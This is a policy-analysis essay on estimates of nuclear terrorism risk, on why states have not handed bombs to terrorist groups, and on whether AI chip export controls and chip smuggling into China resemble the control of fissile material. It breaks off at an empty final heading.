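Mueller put a number on the difficulty. He listed 20 steps that a terrorist group would have to complete and concluded that its chance of success was worse than one in a million. If each step has a one-half chance, and the chances are independent, the group's chance of completing all 20 is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095, or about one in 1.05 million.

The result depends almost entirely on the probability chosen for each step. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success, the overall chance is about 12 per cent, more than 100,000 times Mueller's one in a million. At 0.85 it is about 4 per cent, so lowering the chance at every step by five percentage points cuts the overall chance by two-thirds. This supports Levi's point that many modest defences can add up. Mueller's estimate therefore depends on the assumption that a typical step has no better than an even chance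 of success.

Allison argues that Mueller's calculation misuses probability. A group would complete some of the steps before it tried to acquire material, so those steps have a probability of 1 for any group that has got that far. Other steps may be unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country. Mueller also assumes that the authorities would notice a theft. According to Allison, there are 18 documented cases of trafficking in highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody had reported the material missing in any of them before the police seized it.

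The steps are not independent either. A group that recruits scientists and keeps secrets well at one stage will probably do so at the next. Suppose that one group in ten is competent and has a 0.9 chance of passing each of 20 steps, while the other nine have a 0.5 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.54, and raising that to the 20th power gives a chance of about one in 225,000 of completing them all. But the true average across the ten groups is about one in 82, nearly all of it from the competent group.

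Dependence between steps can also lower the plotters' chances. Recruiting more specialists improves the technical work but adds people who might talk, and a single informer can ruin all the remaining steps at once.

A group may also get more than one try. If it can attempt each step up to three times, with a 50 per cent chance of success each time, its chance of passing that step rises to 87.5 per cent, and its chance of completing all 20 rises from one in a million to about 7 per cent. A group can try again after some failures, such as a purchase from a swindler who keeps the money, but usually not after an arrest. The more often failure ends in arrest, the closer the group's chance of success is to Mueller's estimate.

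### Bunn's model

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) estimates how often groups attempt nuclear terrorism and how often an attempt succeeds. Its main example assumes that two groups are capable enough to have some chance of success, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year.

An attempt can take one of four forms. For each, Bunn guesses how often a group would choose it and how often it would work:

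| Way of getting a weapon or material | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft with inside help | 30% | 30% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 20 per cent chance that an attempt obtains a weapon or enough material for one. Bunn then allows a 40 per cent chance that the group can turn what it has into a working bomb, and a 70 per cent chance that it delivers and detonates it. An attempt therefore ends in an attack with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6 per cent. With 0.6 attempts a year, the risk is about 3.4 per cent a year and 29 per cent over a decade. (The paper misprints 0.05 as 0.5 in one line, but the result is correct.)

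Twenty independent steps would give Bunn's 5.6 per cent if each had about an 87 per cent chance of success. So he and Mueller differ over whether a typical step has an even chance of success or is one that a capable group usually completes.

Bunn calls his inputs "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to try their own. Halving both the chance of acquiring material and the chance of making it into a bomb reduces the risk to 8 per cent a decade. His assumed rate of attempts may also be high. He counts only three to six known attempts in the 15 years before he wrote, or a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an attempt each year for each of two groups. He raises the figure to 30 per cent to allow for undetected attempts. At 15 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the ten-year risk is about 16 per cent.

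The US senator Richard Lugar polled security experts in 2005, and their average answer was also 29 per cent. Allison cites the match as a reason to take the threat seriously, but Bunn says it was a coincidence. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, called the calculation plausible but an attack unlikely, because fissile material is so hard to obtain.

The model can also show how much police and intelligence work might matter. Bunn considers a policy that removes a fifth of the groups and lowers the success rate of the rest by 40 per cent, and reports that the ten-year risk falls from 29 to 9.4 per cent. But he seems to have applied the 40 per cent cut to the yearly risk of 3.4 per cent instead of the 5.6 per cent chance for each attempt. With the right figure, the ten-year risk falls to about 15 per cent. That is still a large reduction without securing any nuclear material,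 so someone who accepts Bunn's model can also accept much of what Levi says about disrupting plots.

### Twenty years without an attack

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb in the two decades since Bunn published his model. His main estimate put the chance of two decades without an attack at 0.71 × 0.71, or about one half. A sceptic who thought an attack practically impossible would have put it near one. The absence of an attack is therefore only about twice as likely on the sceptic's view as on Bunn's. Someone who thought the two views equally likely in 2006 should now give Bunn's about one chance in three.

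The same lack of attacks is much stronger evidence against higher forecasts. Allison wrote in 2004 that an attack on a major city within a decade was more likely than not if governments carried on as they were. In an article for NDU Press (2018), he wrote that a risk of 10 per cent a year would make an attack almost certain over 50 years. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that he put the risk of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year.

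| Assumed risk of an attack | Chance of 20 quiet years | How far silence favours someone who expected no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8% a decade | 84% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 29% a decade | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 50% a decade | 25% | 4 to 1 |
| 10% a year | 12% | 8 to 1 |
| 20% a year | 1% | 87 to 1 |

A constant risk as high as Garwin's is now very hard to defend, but the absence of nuclear terrorist attacks has barely weakened Bunn's lower estimate. Waiting longer will not settle the matter soon, because the evidence would reach 20 to one against Bunn's main estimate only after nearly 90 years without an attack.

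Bunn argues that probably no group had both the wish and the ability to try to build a bomb before the late 1980s, when Aum and al-Qaeda began to take shape. If he is right, the lack of a non-state bomb before then is not evidence of what such a group could do.

The risk may also have fallen since 2006 because governments removed fissile material from many badly guarded sites and pursued al-Qaeda around the world. Bunn calculated that better security at nuclear sites could cut the ten-year risk from 29 to 14 per cent. At that rate, the chance of two decades without a nuclear terrorist attack would be about 74 per cent. Allison explicitly warned of what would happen without further action. He can fairly say that governments did act, but this makes his forecast difficult to test.

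The lack of any known acquisition could be stronger evidence than the lack of an explosion. Bunn's figures imply about 12 serious attempts in 20 years, each with a one in five chance of obtaining a weapon or enough material, so the chance that all 12 would fail is only about 7 per cent. If governments could be sure that no group had obtained enough material, the record would count about 14 to one against this part of the model. They cannot be sure, because a group might have material that it has never managed to use. But the model implies two or three acquisitions by now, and no intelligence service has publicly confirmed one.

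Experts still disagree. *Nuclear Terrorism, the Last 40 Years* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016) contains opposing views. In it, John Lauder, a former director of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, argued that the threat was growing.

### Would a group with enough material succeed?

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a group that held enough fissile material could make a bomb that worked.

Bunn's figure is 40 per cent, so he expects most such groups to fail at this point. If the true figure were 4 per cent, his ten-year risk would fall from 29 to about 3 per cent. The chance of two decades without an attack would then be 93 or 94 per cent, close to the prediction of someone who expected no attack at all. The absence of attacks therefore cannot show whether organisation is a serious barrier or an almost absolute one.

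Experts disagree about how hard it would be for a non-state group to build a bomb. Mueller cites Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, who wrote that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". Stephen Younger, a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos, called the idea of terrorists making a bomb in isolation "far-fetched at best". Allison cites Theodore Taylor, who designed American bombs and considered the work very easy for anyone who had the material. Taylor warned in the 1970s that terrorists might soon build one. None have, but that may be because none had the material, so the failed forecast does not prove him wrong about the difficulty of the work.

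Allison also reports that Joe Biden, as a senator, asked the American nuclear weapons laboratories whether they could build a crude device if they had the nuclear material. They built one from parts they could buy legally. This suggests that the parts other than the nuclear material are not a chokepoint. It is much weaker evidence that terrorists could build a device, because the builders were professionals who had a laboratory's support and no need to hide.

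*The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2008) cites a scenario in which 19 people work on a bomb for roughly a year. Al-Qaeda kept its plans for September 2001 secret with a similar number of hijackers, which suggests that a team of this size can avoid detection. But building a bomb takes rarer skills than flying a plane, and a group might find people with those skills only by approaching strangers, as al-Qaeda did in Pakistan.

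Governments could get better evidence by testing teams without weapons experience under the limits that a hunted group would face, and could publish whether the teams succeeded without publishing how. The classified studies that Bunn and colleagues cite may already include similar tests. Captured records could show whether leaders dropped their nuclear plans because they could not find material, doubted their own people, or preferred other weapons. Mueller's view would gain strong support if investigators discovered a group that had held enough material for years without producing a bomb. Catching a group with a nearly finished weapon would support Bunn's view, even if the police had stopped it in time.

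## The view that governments refused to share the bomb

A non-state group would not need to enrich or steal uranium if a government gave it a bomb, but no government is known to have done so. Bunn and Mueller, who disagree about much else, both think a deliberate gift is unlikely. In Bunn's model, a group that seeks a weapon or material from a state has a 5 per cent chance of getting it. Raising that chance to 50 per cent would increase the average attempt's chance of obtaining a weapon or material from 20 per cent to 29 per cent. Both men's estimates therefore depend partly on governments continuing to refuse.

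### Why a sponsor would need to stay anonymous

In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press explain the refusal by self-interest. They argue that a government that wanted to destroy an enemy's city could use its own missiles or special forces, but the enemy would retaliate. Using terrorists makes sense only if the government can stay anonymous and so escape retaliation. A leader who did not care about retaliation would have no reason to trust anyone else with the attack.

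To expose the sponsor, investigators would have to identify the group and then connect it to a government. There have been no nuclear terrorist attacks to study, so Lieber and Press used conventional ones to estimate how often investigators identify the group. They took more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008 from the Global Terrorism Database, which an American research consortium compiles, and counted how many had a known perpetrator. Their results appear in two summaries, Lieber and Press's *The Sham of All Fears* and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013):

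| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| Worldwide, up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| Worldwide, 100 deaths or more | 73% |
| On the soil of the US or a major ally, 10 deaths or more | 97% (36 of 37) |

Lieber and Press think the rate rises with the number of deaths because governments search harder after a worse attack.

Lieber and Press use a list of known state sponsors to trace a terrorist group to its sponsor. A leader would give a bomb only to a group he had worked with for years, because its members would have to keep the secret indefinitely. Few established groups have a state sponsor, and those that do usually have only one. According to *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2013), Lieber and Press counted six states that sponsored terrorist groups, of which only Pakistan had nuclear weapons. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear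 Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that Pakistan would hardly stake its survival on Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, and that Iran would hardly trust Lashkar-e-Taiba, which is based in Pakistan.

American officials often worry that their forensic methods could not reliably trace a bomb's material to the country that made it. Lieber and Press reply that investigators usually solve terrorist attacks with informants, intercepted calls and tips from allies. Other governments would also help in order to clear their own names, as Iran and Pakistan did after September 2001.

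Even if a sponsor stayed hidden, it would lose control of its weapon. The group might reveal who supplied the weapon or pick a different target, and the CSBA, a defence research institute in Washington, points out that the target could be the sponsor itself. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, adds that a state gains power and prestige from nuclear weapons and has little reason to share either with an armed group. The state can control the group more easily by rationing ordinary weapons.

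### How well conventional attacks predict nuclear ones

The 97 per cent figure comes from only 37 attacks. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent, which would give the attackers a one in seven chance of escaping identification. The rate also depends on whether an attack counts as traced when the group itself admitted to it. A reader of Lieber and Press's summary asked how many cases had relied on such an admission, which a group working secretly for a government would have promised not to make. Press had already pointed out in the same discussion that the United States blamed al-Qaeda for the September 2001 attacks well before the group claimed them, but one case cannot show how often groups are identified without an admission.

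A nuclear explosion would destroy much of the evidence at the scene, and a sponsor would have planned for secrecy from the start. Both could make a nuclear attack harder to trace than the attacks in the database. But investigators would mount a far larger search, and Leah notes that a nuclear weapon can come from only a few places, whereas terrorists can get guns and explosives from many.

Tracing the group to its sponsor is less certain, since Lieber and Press did not measure how often investigators do so. But their conclusion does not need a rate near 97 per cent. If investigators identified the group 73 per cent of the time and could prove who had sponsored it in only half of those cases, the sponsor would still face a better than one in three chance of exposure. Few leaders would accept that risk of losing their country.

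The fact that no government has given a bomb away is weaker evidence for this theory than it seems. Lieber and Press count only one sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons in 2013, so few governments have had both a bomb and a group to give it to. Some of those governments may never have wanted a nuclear attack, so fear of discovery would not have been what stopped them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts the conclusion but thinks the statistics merely confirm something fairly obvious, because no sane government would give such a weapon to people it did not command.

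### Rogue officials, cash sales and misjudgement

Parts of a government may act independently. Another reader of Lieber and Press's summary pointed out that part of Pakistan's security apparatus had probably sheltered Osama bin Laden, and that the United States had done little to punish Pakistan for it. A government might therefore pass on a bomb and blame a faction. Press replied by imagining an adviser who proposes to Iran's supreme leader that Hezbollah bomb Israel and Iran then blame a rogue commander. He predicted that the leader would hang the adviser, because nobody would stake his country on his enemies' mercy.

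Press's reply works against a leader who would use a rogue officer as an excuse, but less well against an officer who really acts without permission. Khan sold centrifuges from inside a state programme for years, however much his superiors knew. The threat of retaliation gives leaders a reason to watch such people, but it cannot ensure that leaders stop them.

A seller who wants money might deal with a group it has never sponsored. North Korea cannot have been one of Lieber and Press's six sponsors, because it had tested nuclear weapons by 2013, but it had already helped Syria build a reactor. Investigators who identified such a buyer would find no long partnership linking it to the seller, but they would have only a few nuclear states to examine. The seller would also have to trust strangers to keep its secret. In *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2016), Litwak considers North Korea the one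 state that might sell a weapon or nuclear technology to terrorists. He wants the United States to warn North Korea's rulers explicitly that a sale could lead to their overthrow by non-nuclear means.

Leaders can also misjudge the risk, as Saddam Hussein did when he invaded Kuwait. A leader too cautious to attack openly might still attack in secret if he overestimated his chance of staying hidden. Lieber and Press find it hard to imagine a leader with that mix of caution and boldness, but they partly concede the point when they say leaders will be deterred if they understand how likely discovery is. They also want American officials to stop playing down their ability to trace an attack, in case an enemy believes them.

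Lieber and Press doubt that a lack of proof would protect a sponsor from retaliation. If Hezbollah had just used a nuclear weapon, for example, they doubt that Israel would spare Iran because it was uncertain of Iran's role. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 supports their view, because one of its main justifications was the fear that Iraq might give nuclear material to terrorists, even though no nuclear terrorist attack had taken place.

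### Deterring theft

These arguments all concern a government that chooses to give a weapon away, and Lieber and Press did not study theft. A government can also lose a weapon because its guards are careless, its officials take bribes or the state collapses. Litwak calls this leakage. In the Real Instituto Elcano's *Global Terrorism and Nuclear Proliferation after 9/11*, he judges it more likely than a deliberate transfer and is most concerned about Russia and Pakistan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also thinks terrorists would be more likely to steal fissile material than to receive a bomb.

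Litwak distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in return for an act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act harder. The threat of punishment can influence a government that is deciding whether to give a weapon away. It has less effect on leakage, because the government has not chosen to release the material and may not know it is missing. Preventing theft depends mostly on denial, through measures such as better locks, guards and records of the material.

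Since 2006 the United States has said it would hold "fully accountable" any state that helps terrorists obtain nuclear weapons. There is much dispute about whether this should apply to a government that was merely negligent. Litwak thinks the fear of blame could make such governments guard their material better, but warns that too much emphasis on punishment could make them less willing to cooperate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Report Calls for New Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* quotes a similar warning from Michael Levi's 2008 report on deterring state sponsors, that indiscriminate threats could undermine nuclear security. A government that expected punishment for a theft might hide it, for example, and other countries would then lose their best chance to recover the material.

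### The Soviet collapse

The most serious test of whether a failing state could keep control of its nuclear weapons came in 1991. Allison (2012) writes in *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?* that 35,000 nuclear weapons were spread over thousands of sites when the Soviet Union broke up. About 22,000 were tactical weapons, designed mainly for battlefield use, and some were small enough to fit in a duffel bag. In December 1991 Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary, said that if the Soviets had 25,000 weapons and kept control of 99 per cent, they could still lose as many as 250.

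Conditions in the following years made that plausible. According to Harvard Magazine's *Russia's "Loose Nukes"* (2000), guards repeatedly went without pay, security equipment was decaying, and corruption was widespread. The threat of American retaliation against Russia would have done little to deter an unpaid guard from selling what he guarded.

Yet all the tactical weapons in the other former Soviet republics went back to Russia, and Russia Matters (2021) reported that nobody had found a Soviet weapon outside Russian control in the 30 years since the collapse. That was a far better result than Cheney's example, since even 99.99 per cent success with 25,000 weapons would have left two or three missing. A stolen weapon might still be hidden, but nobody has used one.

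Allison gives much of the credit to cooperation between the American and Russian governments. The United States spent $20 billion over two decades on the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped secure the former Soviet arsenal. This was deterrence by denial, and it depended on a Russian government that wanted to keep its weapons and would accept help from a former enemy. Russia had ended that cooperation by the time Litwak wrote in 2016.

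Fissile material was harder to keep track of than finished weapons, and thieves stole some of it. In 1994 the United States removed 600 kg of enriched uranium from Kazakhstan. Harvard Magazine reports that Russian officials had not known the stock existed and that it was 4 per cent larger than the local authorities had estimated. The difference was about 23 kg, nearly a significant quantity if most of it was uranium-235. A thief could have taken that much without the records showing a loss, and a government's wish to keep its material does not protect stock it does not know it has.

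### Iran's enriched uranium

Outsiders have been unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025, even though its government has not collapsed. Iran had previously declared 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent uranium-235, compared with the 90 per cent usual in weapons. If all of it was at 60 per cent, that was about ten and a half significant quantities. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. Iran then kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026.

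The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg, and that it did not know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). It was therefore "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Five days later its head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Inspectors have recently had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

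The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60 per cent uranium may be in tunnels at Isfahan, according to CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026), a Vietnamese report that draws on news agencies. Satellite images show a truck taking 18 containers into a tunnel at Isfahan on 9 June 2025, four days before the bombing. Some of the rest may be at Natanz, and the strikes may have destroyed some elsewhere. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the attacks began before inspectors could visit. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

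The lack of access is not evidence that Iran has diverted the uranium, and the agency has not reported that any of it reached a non-state group. Iran has strong reasons to keep the uranium. It is valuable in negotiations because the United States wants it, and it would shorten the path to a bomb if Iran decided to build one. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays a CNN report that Iran has collapsed tunnels and mined the access points to the stockpile, which would hinder thieves as well as an American removal team.

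But the war has weakened two of the conditions deterrence depends on. A government already under attack has less to lose from retaliation, and any claim that its uranium had been stolen would be harder to disprove after 18 months without inspections. Iran would still be an obvious suspect, because the IAEA says no other state without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to 60 per cent. If the government fell, the threat of retaliation would no longer protect the stockpile. Press acknowledged in 2013 that chaos after a collapse in Iran might put a bomb in a rogue commander's hands, but he and Lieber had studied only intentional transfers.

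### Why the owners kept it

Governments did share nuclear technology with one another, as France did with Israel and North Korea with Syria, but they had more reason to refuse a non-state group. Another government has territory and leaders that its enemies can threaten, whereas a group in hiding might use the bomb and leave its supplier to face the retaliation. The difficulty of making fissile material and of working in secret helps explain why no group built a bomb, but it cannot explain why none received one. That part of the split depended on governments, which, unlike companies that publish the weights of their AI models, had strong reasons not to share what they had built.

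## The case that AI chips would divide actors as fissile material did

Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whatever the weapon is for, but the inputs an actor needs for AI depend on its aim. An organisation that only wants a model to do a particular job, such as finding flaws in software, may not care who trained it. Someone who wants to do harm with a model may also need things that no model supplies, such as a laboratory. Chips are most likely to be a chokepoint for actors that want to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date), because that takes by far the most chips.

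### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare the production chains for enriched uranium and AI models. An enrichment plant turns mined uranium into reactor fuel or weapons material. A chip factory turns raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that may be harmless or dangerous. Both chains are slow and expensive, and inspectors could count what passes through them. A government could therefore track chips from the factory to the data centre, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material.

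Sastry and colleagues explain in a note that an AI chip resembles a centrifuge, because it is where the processing happens, and that a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. The finished model corresponds to the enriched uranium. Smuggled chips are therefore closer to the centrifuges that Khan sold than to the grams of uranium that police have seized from thieves. But chips are far easier to use than centrifuges. Libya owned complete centrifuges for five years without finishing a small cascade, whereas an AI chip arrives in working order, and many ordinary companies employ engineers who can run it.

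Chips are clearly easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because so few companies make them. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while some steps in chip production depend on a single company. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), though critical of the comparison, names the main chip companies. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Nvidia in the United States dominates their design. Khan had the details of nearly 100 suppliers, whereas a buyer whom these three companies refuse has very few alternatives.

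Chips are harder to control in other ways. They are not radioactive, so the radiation detectors used at borders cannot find them. Inspectors can also work out more about the likely use of enriched uranium from its composition than they can about the use of a chip.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and every resale would have to be reported to the authorities. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. The chips could also report which country they were in and shut down if moved.

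These proposals are aimed at terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain one another instead by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They suggest that the United States encourage China to guard its own chips, as it once helped Russia guard its uranium, because neither the United States nor China gains if terrorists get the chips.

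As evidence that chips matter so much, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that a frontier developer needs many chips, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that chip controls would substantially limit what terrorists can do, since terrorists who got hold of somebody else's model would not have to train one. They recognise the problem, and also want developers to protect model weights from theft and stop customers from misusing their models.

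### What the critics dispute

AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input that its owners can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips into China. Chinese manufacturers may eventually make equally good ones, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

Supporters of chip controls accept much of this. Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to erode the controls, and suggest that controls may affect when an actor gets a capability more than whether it does. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up. Both sides expect delay, but they disagree about how long it will last and whether it deserves the comparison with nuclear weapons. Defenders of nuclear supplier controls make a similar case for delay.

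AI Frontiers makes a better argument about strategic value. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. An actor with half the material for a bomb has no bomb, whereas a developer with half as many chips as its rival can still build a model, though a weaker or later one. Chip controls therefore have no obvious moment of failure like a first nuclear test. They could keep a country some way behind the frontier for years while leaving it with models good enough for most military and commercial purposes.

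Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, grant that governments can control compute, because only a few countries make chips powerful enough to train advanced models. But they object that nothing separates civil AI from military AI. A model that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. By contrast, they say, a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, which they describe as having no peaceful purpose.

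Enrichment and reprocessing both have civil uses, so the line between civil and military nuclear work was not always clear. But inspectors can measure enrichment, and Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium caused alarm partly because ordinary power reactors do not need it. An inspector in a data centre might learn how large a training run was, but could not tell from its size whether people would use the model to design medicines or poisons.

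An exporter therefore cannot easily approve chips for peaceful use and refuse them for harmful use, so it has to decide based on the buyer, which the United States does mainly by country. Identifying this difference from nuclear technology is a useful result of the comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and concluded that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself valuable.

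### Smuggled chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The best evidence about who chip controls can stop therefore concerns a powerful state and its companies, which are much harder to stop than the terrorists Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China equivalent in computing power to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's. The American developer xAI alone had about as much at the time.

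Epoch AI reached these figures in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median estimate of about 530,000. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of known dealers and how much each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

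The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have discovered between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It combines the ranges from two methods into one that is narrower than either, but acknowledges that much of the narrowing comes from averaging them. The two methods also share some cases and press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Two other groups of analysts have produced similar figures, but Epoch AI took part of its method from one of them, and the other built on the same earlier work.

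Many of the cases are still allegations. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment to China. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of it arrived. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. The smallest case in Epoch AI's list involves a student with six chips.

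Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

The trade in banned chips is much more open than the trade in stolen uranium. In 2024, reporters found more than 70 dealers offering banned chips in China, where selling them is legal, and one dealer said that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Another broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia's staff came to check that the equipment was properly installed. A thief with a few hundred grams of uranium has no such market, but anyone with the money to buy a few hundred chips would have little difficulty finding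 a seller.

### Licensed, rented and home-made chips

China also gets a great deal of compute without smuggling. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the American rules, and sold China H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States required a licence in April 2025. In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on such sales from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

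The United States approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. That is almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the chips differ in power and those approved for sale may not have been delivered. China has itself restricted imports of some American chips. Still, licensing decisions could matter as much as smuggling. Washington similarly once put its need for Pakistan's help ahead of its objections to Pakistan's uranium enrichment.

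Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. In 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover a company that rented computing time on chips in, say, Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. A White House adviser said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Epoch AI's estimates leave out rented compute, so Chinese developers had access to more compute than the chips inside China provided.

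China's own production was small by comparison in 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire calculates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produced at most about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. That figure assumes Huawei made 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate. McGuire expected that ratio to fall to 2 per cent by 2027 because export controls on chipmaking machines had left Chinese factories with older technology.

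Some of Huawei's supply came from outside China. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million chip components for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which the controls should have prevented. The controls failed at the narrowest point in the supply chain, where they should be easiest to apply.

McGuire argues for keeping the controls, and his figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts. One already looks doubtful. He expected Huawei to have no chip better than the H200 until the last quarter of 2027, but in September 2026 the company said its next generation would be ready three quarters earlier than planned. If that is the same chip, and Huawei can make it in large numbers, China will depend less on American chips than he predicted. But designing a good chip is easier than making millions of them, and his argument rested mostly on the shortage of factories.

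The controls have not stopped China from training competitive models. The Straits Times reports that recent models from Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have put pressure on American companies. The controls have probably slowed China, since DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. The delay is as hard to measure as it was for Pakistan's enrichment programme.

The same rules cover Iran and North Korea. Neither has announced a frontier model, but neither have most of the countries that are free to buy chips. For Iran and North Korea, a shortage of money, electricity or engineers could explain this just as well as a shortage of chips.

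### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the country's export controls, issued a rule on rented compute. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company from a restricted country access to more than a certain amount of computing power (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that share their work count as one. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or stop. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion, and it formally ends an unenforced control on exporting model weights.

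The restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule covers a customer if it, or the company that ultimately owns it, has its headquarters in one of them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a company from one of these countries. Suppliers cannot protect themselves by failing to ask. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowing something, in export law, includes being aware that it is highly probable.

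The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the owner of the chips sent nothing to the customer. The bureau also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought they did not already cover it. It now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals.

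The government set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of a chip's computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company can therefore still rent up to that many H100s from a foreign data centre without triggering this part of the rule.

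### What 750 chips can do

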